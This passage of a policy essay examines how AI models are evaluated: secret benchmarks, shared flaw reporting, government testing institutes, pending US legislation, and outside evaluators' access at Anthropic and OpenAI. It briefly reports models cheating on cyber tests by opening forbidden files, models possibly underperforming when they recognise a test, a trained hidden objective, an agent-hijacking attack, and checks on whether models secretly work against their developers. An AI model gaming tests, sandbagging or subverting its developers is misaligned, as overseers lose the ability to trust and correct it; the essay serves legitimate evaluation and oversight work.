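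Some of these checks are inexpensive. Before testing begins, the custodian can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of questions. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code to see whether the custodian changed any questions, for example to help or hurt a particular model. The custodian can also keep a list of everyone who has seen the questions and let a rotating panel of outside experts examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If a panel checks 60 of DualChem's 600 questions and finds 15 faulty, it can report that the test has a serious problem without revealing any questions. Someone other than the custodian should choose the experts, and none of them should work for a company whose models are being tested.

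### Results that others can compare

Scores are easier to share than questions because they stay useful however many people see them, but they are hard to compare. Two evaluators who both report 70 per cent may have given the model different tools, numbers of attempts or amounts of computing power. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on computing power changes both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. In February 2026, Epoch AI substantially upgraded the software through which models attempt SWE-bench Verified, so a model's score could rise without any change to the model.

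A useful common format would record the exact versions of the model and the test, these settings, and the result for every question. Average scores don't show which questions a model got wrong. If two models each answer 70 of 100 chemistry questions correctly, one may have failed the 30 hardest and the other a random 30. That difference would matter to a safety officer worried about advanced weapons knowledge. Researchers also need results for each question to estimate its difficulty and to spot signs of a leak, such as a weak model that suddenly gets the hardest questions right.

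Stanford AIMS Lab publishes results as grids with a row for each model and a column for each question. Its grid for ChemX, a test of extracting chemical information from documents, covers three models and 143 questions. ChemX doesn't publish the models' full answers, so readers can see which model succeeded but not how. Esposito and Zhang propose a larger "benchmark observatory" that would track scores, difficulty and contamination across many tests over time. Those who hold secret tests could also contribute, because a grid can number the questions without printing them.

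Evaluators sometimes need the full record of what a model did during a test. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. If a model finds the answer in a file it wasn't supposed to open, the score counts that as a success, and an evaluator has to read the record to discover the cheating. The record usually contains the questions and sometimes a working attack, so evaluators may want to share it only with one another.

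### One flaw, many companies

People also find faults outside formal tests, where the lack of a common format has more immediate consequences. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, said in his 2025 talk *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that someone who finds a flaw in an AI model usually keeps quiet, emails one company, or posts it on social media before anyone else does. Reporting works better in ordinary software security, where researchers have established channels for it and Google alone paid them $12 million in a year.

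Longpre and his co-authors proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with enough detail for the recipient to reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. They also proposed legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), their third proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every affected company and keep a public record of known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. The centre would be especially valuable for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since the person who finds one has little reason to spend days telling everyone affected.

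By July 2026 the group had built part of this. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that they collected different information, classified harms in incompatible ways and had different rules on what they could share. A researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could need a day or more to fill in the forms.

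The researchers' own system, FLARE-AI, asks for six pieces of information and offers up to 30 fields if they are relevant. It produces one report that both people and software can read, and suggests who should receive it. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, possible recipients include developers, government agencies and the university's Software Engineering Institute, which already coordinates reports of ordinary software vulnerabilities. But in July FLARE-AI was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it directly. A better form will achieve little unless a recipient reads the report and has the authority to fix the problem.

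Other groups are building separate schemes. In December 2025 the non-profit Future Society called for a national database of AI incidents in the United States, and several other organisations supported the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). In August 2026 an alliance of over 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, announced its own standard for reporting incidents with AI agents, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). Its members must report near misses as well as actual harm, which is an improvement on collecting only cases of harm. But if each scheme adopts its own categories, researchers will soon have more forms to fill in. The schemes could keep separate databases and still agree on a small set of shared fields, such as the model, the version, what happened and whether anyone can repeat it.

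### How much to publish

Sending a flaw report to more people also makes it more likely to leak before anyone has fixed the problem. Suppose a jailbreak affects 12 companies, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the report. The chance of at least one leak is 22 per cent (1 minus 0.98 to the power of 12). If the researcher tells only one company, the chance is 2 per cent, but the other 11 companies' customers stay unprotected against anyone who discovers the jailbreak independently. For a widespread jailbreak that is easy to rediscover, telling all 12 is probably right. For a rare method of getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, a coordinator might first send the details only to developers whose models it has confirmed to be vulnerable.

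The same balance applies to tests of dangerous knowledge. Publishing DualChem's questions and answers would let other chemists correct them, but it would also help developers train on them and might give useful hints to someone with bad intentions. Publishing scores and refusal rates is much less dangerous, and customers and legislators need them to judge whether safeguards are working. Revealing which model is most willing to answer carries some risk, because an attacker could choose that one. But attackers can already find this out by trying several models, which most customers won't do.

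Evaluators may also be able to write useful tests that contain nothing dangerous. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an opinion piece on chemical weapons, proposes an open benchmark for testing whether models can spot signs of a weapons programme, such as a suspicious pattern of purchases. It would use cases that are already public, so publishing it would add no hazardous information. The benchmark would be a good way to find out whether AI can help inspectors. However, it wouldn't measure how much a model can help a novice make a weapon, and developers could still train on the published cases, so it would complement a secret test rather than replace one.

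For most flaws, publishing after a delay is better than permanent secrecy. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a problem before they publish it. This protects users at first and gives the company a deadline. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can respond by changing its safeguards for every customer at once. The deadline works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall the old copies, and a jailbreak published after the deadline will still work on them.

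## Government institutes and public testing facilities

A government can pay for AI testing out of taxes, as it does for weather forecasts, and give the results away. Taxpayers can't opt out, so nobody uses the results without contributing. Evaluators have to please the politicians who set their budget, but not the developers whose models they test. Officials also have to decide things that prices would determine in a market, such as whose model to test first.

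In the United States, Congress can pass a law that authorises a testing programme and caps its funding, but it provides the money through a separate appropriation. A programme can therefore be authorised and still have almost nothing to spend. CAISI, by contrast, gets some money every year, but no law sets out its responsibilities.

The table compares four public facilities. CAISI and UK AISI test the most advanced models. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) scores models on secret data, and the European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities let companies try out products in realistic settings.

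| | Who pays | Who may bring a system | What it runs | Who sees the result | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | US Congress | Developers with a voluntary agreement | Tests of advanced models, mainly for security risks | The developer and officials; the public until June 2026 | Access to the model and staff time |
| UK AISI | UK Parliament | Developers that agree to take part | Tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The developer and officials; the public sees selected findings | Access to the model and staff time |
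| AITE | US Congress | Anyone who accepts the rules | Fixed tasks on blind data | Everyone | The work of fitting the model to NIST's interface |
| EU facilities | The EU, member states and users | Companies with products near to market | Trials in hospitals, farms, factories and cities | Mainly the customer | A price, often subsidised |

### What earlier public testing was worth

NIST has twice commissioned the research institute RTI to estimate the value of testing infrastructure. The first study, *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), dealt with ordinary software. RTI asked software developers and users in financial services and in vehicle and aircraft manufacturing how much they spent on finding, repairing and working around errors. It estimated how much of this spending would disappear if better standards, test suites and measuring tools let developers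 catch more errors early.

RTI put the annual cost of poor testing infrastructure at about $1.8 billion in the manufacturing industries and $3.3 billion in financial services. It extrapolated from these figures to a cost of $59.5 billion for the whole American economy, with users bearing more than half. Improvements that RTI considered feasible would have saved about $22 billion a year.

The two industries account for only about 9 per cent of the $59.5 billion, and the rest assumes that other industries have similar losses. The savings estimate also depends on people's guesses about tools that didn't exist. The $22 billion saving doesn't subtract the cost of the infrastructure, so it isn't a return on public spending. The finding about users is more relevant to AI. If customers bear most of the cost of errors, developers will spend too little on preventing errors, as the underinvestment model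 predicts.

RTI's second study, published in 2010, examined the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a programme NIST had run since 1992. When TREC began, researchers had no large shared test of search software. NIST gives every team the same documents and search requests, and each team sends back a ranked list of the documents its software found. NIST pools the documents near the top of the lists, and human assessors judge whether each one is relevant. NIST then scores every team against these judgements, which other researchers can reuse for years. If the judging takes 1,000 hours, 40 teams that each did it themselves would need 40,000 hours in total.

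RTI used a survey of researchers in companies and universities to estimate that each dollar NIST and its partners spent on TREC produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for American search researchers. This range excludes benefits to people who use search engines. RTI separately estimated that, without TREC, American internet users would have spent up to about 3 billion more hours searching between 1999 and 2009.

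These numbers are encouraging, but people who benefited from TREC supplied much of the evidence, and they had to imagine what they would have done without it. NIST also chose to study a programme that was widely thought to have succeeded. The result applies best to tests that help many developers improve ordinary products. It is less informative about searches for dangerous capabilities, whose main benefit is preventing disasters. Unlike many AI tests, TREC's test collections also stayed useful after publication.

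### CAISSI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests American models under voluntary agreements and also evaluates foreign ones. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at about $15 million, because it adds half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years.

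By 2024 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the AI Safety Institute, had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 it announced that it had renegotiated them and would also test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website the same month. White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and republished by Hindustan Times.

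CAISI has lost two directors in a year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the executive order. Staff kept testing models for the government. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* said officials had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials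 who withheld their names to protect current staff.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and CAISSI did lack attention before. It seems to have tested Mythos or Fable only days before the government imposed export controls on both Anthropic models, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the tested model could do. But Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the decision. The people who influenced it were presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, who disagreed with one another.

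### The UK's AI Security Institute

UK AISI says its funding is £66 million a year (roughly $88 million), which is consistent with both press comparisons. The Associated Press says CAISSI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which counts the loan, says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

The institute publishes research papers, software such as Inspect, and some of its findings on particular models. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests on more than 30 advanced models. Such a report is useful because the same team tests many companies' models, whereas a system card normally covers only one company's products.

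Transformer also compared the two institutes through the documents that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISSI's staff, because companies choose what to put in their cards and CAISSI may have reported some findings only in classified form. Transformer says that CAISSI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The comparison is better evidence of how much outsiders can see of the work that each institute's funding pays for.

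UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers. Its influence comes from its work with regulators and other agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and from personal connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her dual role helps the institute's findings reach someone who can act on them, but it could become awkward if the institute found a serious fault in a model the government was about to buy or promote.

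### How NIST scores a model

AITE serves a wider group of developers than either institute. A developer signs a participation agreement, adapts its model to NIST's software interface and joins a queue. NIST then runs the model on data the developer has never seen, in an environment closed to outsiders. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect models and datasets as "controlled unclassified information", a legal category for sensitive government material. Neither the *FAQs* nor the programme's road map mentions a fee.

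An organisation with a good private dataset can join as a data provider. It supplies the data and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform the task. A genetics laboratory, for example, could find out which model reads its images best without building its own testing system or showing developers the images.

According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the first three tests are:

- 641 images of measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. The model gives the probabilities that an image shows one dot, two or none, and NIST calculates how far these are from experts' labels.
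- 10,000 images of short stretches of the human genome, each with a list of genetic variants. The model decides whether all the variants are correct.
- 3,000 sets of three video frames. The model decides whether they show a public safety emergency.

The genome test has the simplest score, the average of two error rates. For example, a model that wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct lists and wrongly accepts 40 per cent of faulty ones scores 0.30. Lower is better, and random guessing would score about 0.5. The emergency test also combines two kinds of error but gives them different weights, since missing a fire may be worse than raising a false alarm.

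NIST's *AITE Test Results* initially listed only an open-source example model from autumn 2025. It scored 0.56 on the genome test (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 0.57), where lower is better, so it did worse than random guessing. On the emergency test it made far fewer serious errors and scored 0.07. The difference is a useful warning to laboratories that assume a model that handles one kind of image well will handle another. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and says that its results are not endorsements.

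NIST posts every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model, so a developer can't have a model tested in private and publish only a good score. But developers can choose not to submit a model, and those most worried about their scores have the most reason not to.

### Testing facilities in Europe

The European Union's public facilities do more validation than verification. In January 2023 the EU launched four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, one each for manufacturing, health care, cities, and farming and food. Each is a network of sites in several countries. A company with a weeding robot can try it in a real field, where mud, shadows and unusual plants may cause errors in a system that did well in the laboratory.

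The four networks have a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. About half comes from the EU's Digital Europe programme and the rest mostly from member states and the participating organisations. Each network therefore gets about €11 million a year, similar to CAISSI's whole appropriation, but the networks spend most of their money on equipment and trials for ordinary products. The users are mainly companies with a nearly finished product, and smaller companies can often get a discount.

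A trial of one company's robot is largely a private good, and the company may keep the report to itself. The public-interest argument for a subsidy is that a small firm couldn't afford to build a test farm or hospital ward for a few weeks' use, while a shared one can serve hundreds of firms. The original funding runs only to the end of 2027, and a facility that then depends on fees will have an incentive to favour large customers.

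The EU's AI Act provides for a different kind of body, the "Union AI testing support structure", which serves regulators. For example, if a national authority suspects that a medical AI product is unsafe but has no laboratory that can examine it, the authority can ask one of these bodies to test the product or give technical advice. The European Commission must designate at least one, but the article requiring this sets no deadline. Until a designated body has staff and equipment, authorities must rely on their own experts or hire outside ones.

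Using one laboratory both to test products for companies and to investigate companies for regulators would save money, because a regulator and a small company may need the same hospital data or test track. But a company may be reluctant to bring an unfinished product to a laboratory that might later give evidence against it. The laboratory would also be investigating some companies that had paid it fees. Separate teams and records would reduce both problems at some extra cost.

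### Rationing computers and people

A public facility that is free to use can still run only as many tests as its budget covers. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 tests of AI agents, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. At that price, the 30,000 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would cost about $55,000. Checking 20 models for ten kinds of failure would cost about $11 million, which is more than Congress gives CAISI in a year. Tasks that take an agent hours can cost many times more per run.

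Evaluators' time is often scarcer than computing power. Kapoor told the Associated Press that an evaluator who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. Evaluators can look for such mistakes by reading the record of each run, but at ten minutes per record, 30,000 records would take one person 5,000 hours, or about three years of work. They can instead read a sample or have another model search for suspicious records, but then they have to check how much the sample or the model misses.

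AITE tests models in the order they arrive. This rule is simple and hard for officials to manipulate, but it does not prioritize models by risk. If a facility can test ten models a month and one company submits six versions of a harmless chatbot, a model that might help someone attack a power station could wait until the following month. A facility could instead rank models by the harm they might do, but this would give officials more discretion. Charging large companies for extra submissions would discourage duplicates without shutting out universities.

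Governments can also expand the supply of shared computing. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme set up in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. The House science committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to put it into law. A wider draft bill would let the programme accept donations of money, services and property, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Donated computing time is welcome, but much of it could come from companies that also build AI models. An evaluator who depends on a company's computers to test its products has a conflict of interest similar to that of one who depends on its fees.

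Government pay and hiring rules add to the shortage of people. The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would let CAISSI hire only 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, and would cap their pay at the vice-president's salary, which is under $300,000 a year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. If the 15 worked in teams of five and each thorough evaluation took six weeks, they could complete about 25 a year, with little time for designing new tests. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number.

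### Which tests a government should develop

Because public staff are scarce, a government has to decide which tests its own people should develop. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI governance group, sets out four options. Government can develop a test itself, work with a contractor, give a grant to an outside organisation, or leave the test to AI companies. The paper offers nine criteria for choosing, which it uses first to identify who is capable of developing the test and then to decide which of those candidates is suitable.

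The order matters because the most capable developer may have the strongest incentive to get the answer wrong. An AI company knows more than anyone about its own model, so it will often pass the first step, but its conflict of interest counts against it in the second. A university may have no such conflict but fail the first step because it lacks security clearance. The table applies this reasoning to four illustrative tests, which do not come from the paper.

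| What the test is for | Who develops it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon | Government | The test needs classified knowledge |
| Whether a model gives away dangerous chemistry | Government and a contractor | Officials know the threats, and a contractor can recruit many chemists |
| Whether hiring models treat applicants fairly | A university or charity with a grant | The test needs no secrets, and companies have a conflict of interest |
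| Whether a company's monitoring catches its own agents misbehaving | The company, with outside checks | Only its staff know the internal systems well |

Thurnherr and colleagues point out that the distinction between developing a test and running it is sometimes unclear. Separating the two jobs can solve part of the problem. For instance, a company could design a test of its own monitoring, and a public institute could choose the cases and run it. A government that funds a test through a grant could also keep some of the questions secret and add new ones later.

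CAISSI and the data company Scale AI used the contractor route to develop the chemistry test DualChem. When Scale AI announced the partnership, it argued that government could create benchmarks and leave the testing to independent organisations, because public laboratories would be expensive and couldn't keep up with demand. Scale AI sells testing, so it benefits from this conclusion, but it is probably right that demand would outgrow a small public laboratory. Under the arrangement, however, developers could choose whether to share their results with the government. Those with good scores would be more willing to do so, which would give officials too favourable a picture of the industry.

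In 2025 the European Commission also issued a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with assessing risks from general-purpose AI. Contracting is quicker than hiring, but a government still needs staff who can tell good work from bad. Without them, it has as much trouble recognising a careful evaluator as any private customer. The paper's other suggestions, including public tools, clear guidelines and help connecting outside evaluators with AI companies, would also need such staff.

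Governments also buy a lot of AI, so they have a customer's reason to test it. Huang (2022), in *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, proposed a federal facility to check models that agencies use to serve the public, partly to prevent discrimination. The testbeds in the more recent draft bill that Nextgov describes would focus on cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats, and critical infrastructure. These subjects suit government because testing them requires secret knowledge. But developers already report little about bias and other social effects, and public testers will not provide this information if they work only on national security.

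### Secrecy, deadlines and political control

The American debate about public testing is now largely about who controls it. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order says it does not create a licensing or approval requirement.

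There are good reasons to put some of this work in an intelligence agency. The NSA has expert hackers with security clearance, and a public list of the attacks a model can perform could help criminals. But classifying test results removes much of their value as a public good. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", and a hospital deciding whether to use the model can't see them. Independent researchers showed that SWE-bench Pro was badly designed, but they couldn't do the same for a classified test. Officials could publish a short summary of the method, the level of risk and whether the developer fixed the problem, while keeping the attacks secret.

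The House bill would keep a civilian centre in NIST and give it a legal basis. The science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The centre's director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, a channel that might have helped during the argument over Mythos and Fable. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called that too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, a House rule barred the committee from exceeding $20 million. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a broader draft bill would give the centre $300 million over three years.

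The June draft would do less to protect the centre's independence. The director could publish evaluations but wouldn't have to, and would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had supplied. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. The draft therefore wouldn't have prevented Burns's removal after four days, and a director who wanted to keep the job could have agreed to June's halt in publication. The law would make the centre harder to abolish, which might help it recruit, but it would expire after five years. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish at least a summary would do more for the centre's credibility.

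The consent rule is a compromise worth keeping in some form. Testing under the bill is voluntary, and companies will be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if their secrets may appear in a public report. Government also couldn't use the information to regulate the company that supplied it. But an evaluator who finds a serious danger might be unable to warn anyone outside government. A narrower rule could protect trade secrets while still letting the centre publish its own conclusions.

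The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to the most capable models before their first release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for a review and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but they could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

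That last rule stops officials from delaying a model indefinitely, whether because they are slow or because they dislike the company. It also makes the strength of the law depend on the size of the NSA's staff. If the NSA can complete 30 reviews a year and developers submit 50 models and major updates, 20 will reach the public without a finished review. A dangerous model could be among them unless the NSA reviews the most worrying ones first. A developer might also time a risky release for a month when several others were due. An exception for unfinished high-risk reviews would prevent this, but it would bring back some of the risk that officials delay a model deliberately.

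Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an earlier Senate proposal, made by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would have had the Department of Energy run compulsory tests and imposed steep daily fines on companies that refused. The department runs the national nuclear laboratories and some of the world's fastest computers, so it already has much of the equipment and many of the cleared scientists that CAISSI lacks.

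Compulsory review would give evaluators more leverage over developers, and politicians more leverage over both. An administration that removed a director partly because he had worked for Anthropic could also press a reviewer to find problems with Anthropic's next model, or to go easy on a company it favours. The risk is greatest when reviews are secret, because outsiders cannot compare how the government treated similar models. A compulsory system therefore needs published criteria and a right of appeal more than a voluntary one does.

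The Trump administration has so far preferred to let companies supervise themselves. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that companies that signed a voluntary safety accord in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to start checking compliance by 31 January 2027.

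Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a public laboratory can check the auditors. In Gujarat's pollution audits, independent engineers repeated only a fifth of the readings, but auditors knew they might be caught. A small centre with secure access to models could similarly repeat the tests from a few randomly chosen audits each year, where those tests are repeatable, and publish how often its results agreed with the auditors'. It would also continue to run the tests that need classified knowledge. This would cost far less than testing every model from scratch, but it would work only if the centre had access to the models and could decide for itself what to publish.

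## Access to AI companies' models and records

Only OpenAI can let an evaluator examine an unreleased OpenAI model, because it keeps the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves) and training records on servers it controls. An evaluator can rent computing power from several suppliers, hire chemists by the hour and download Inspect for free, but if OpenAI refuses access to the model, no other supplier can offer a substitute. Compulsory government review would override a refusal for a few models, but nearly every evaluator of unreleased models now depends on the developer's consent. Open-weight models are a partial exception because anyone can download and examine one without asking, though downloading one doesn't give them the training records or a chance to question the developer's staff.

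Once a company has prepared its records for one evaluator, showing them to a second takes little extra work apart from supervision. Companies limit access mainly to avoid risks such as leaked trade secrets or damage to their reputation.

### What each level of access can show

An evaluator with an ordinary account can send questions to the public product and read the answers. This is enough to check claims about what customers get, such as how often the product misreads a contract or whether a known jailbreak still works. It shows much less about what the model could do if its safeguards failed. If a model refuses 190 of 200 questions about dangerous chemistry and answers the other ten correctly, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered the rest. An ordinary account also gives no access to the more capable models that a company may be using internally.

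To settle the chemistry question, the developer can supply a version of the model without the usual refusals. If that version also gets the 190 questions wrong, the claim that the model lacks the knowledge becomes much stronger. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models with some protections lifted, as well as internal policy documents, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institute sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

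Knowing how a product is designed also helps testers. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, so that its testers could learn how the system worked. They later found two security flaws in the released version and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit either one. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

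Even a model without refusals may do badly on purpose if it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the reasoning it writes before answering. When METR tested GPT-5, it had another AI system review this reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back, and it also exposed many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). But the written reasoning may leave out what led to an answer. Evaluators also have to trust the developer that the version they received matches the one on sale.

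An evaluator with access to a model's weights can retrain the model on a few hundred examples to see whether a hidden ability appears. It can also inspect the activations, the numbers that the model computes as it works. If one pattern of activations appears whenever the model seems to recognise a test, the evaluator can suppress that pattern and see whether the model then behaves worse. These methods help to check claims that a model isn't hiding abilities or behaving well only when tested. However, nobody has a reliable way to read a model's aims from its activations, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence for such claims. An evaluator also can't learn from the weights which tests the company skipped or whether its monitoring failed.

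To check claims about a company's conduct, evaluators need to see its records and talk to its staff. If a developer says it never rewarded a model for deceiving users, an evaluator has to look at the training data and the scoring rules, and ask the engineers about anything that looks odd. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' full reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies had approved which confidential facts it could include.

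Documents can be incomplete, and employees can be mistaken or afraid to speak. Anthropic supplied extra evidence in writing and in conversation for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer's attempts to game the review.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in 2025, suggests that deeper access to a model can help auditors. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Four teams are too few to measure the benefit, and they may have differed in skill.

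### The Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, which says the evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they promised in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Companies could do this without giving anyone employee-like access.

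On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The top tier adds access similar to an employee's. Its only members so far are six METR researchers, who have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

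OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, Transluce builds tools for examining models, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table compares the main terms. Its OpenAI column draws largely on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

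| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR: risks, incidents and safety practices. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report | Apollo: whether models could secretly work against the company. METR: misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals during training |
| Duration | METR: ongoing, under Amodei's commitment. SecureBio: one review, which may lead to more | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
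| Access | METR: close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and records, which differ by evaluator |
| Staff | Employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague | Apollo and Transluce: employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | METR: Anthropic has no veto. SecureBio: only with Anthropic's approval | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
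| Redactions | METR: narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say that a cut was unjustified | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

OpenAI's agreements cover a few questions in some depth. Apollo, for example, will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that hard testing does not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. A team with access only to finished models could examine the second claim, but would need training records for the first and logs of internal use for the third. OpenAI has promised Apollo relevant training data, partly trained copies of models and records of flagged behaviour, so Apollo's access seems reasonably well matched to the claims it will test.

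But OpenAI chose the boundaries. METR can set its own priorities within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but it can't investigate anything else because of what it finds there. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though Amodei listed that job first. METR's role at Anthropic does cover the company's practices.

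The outside researchers given access to OpenAI and Anthropic may have too little time. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Anthropic's arrangement gives six people from Apollo four months, which amounts to two years of one person's work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and he would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators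 as its models improve.

### What an employee says over lunch

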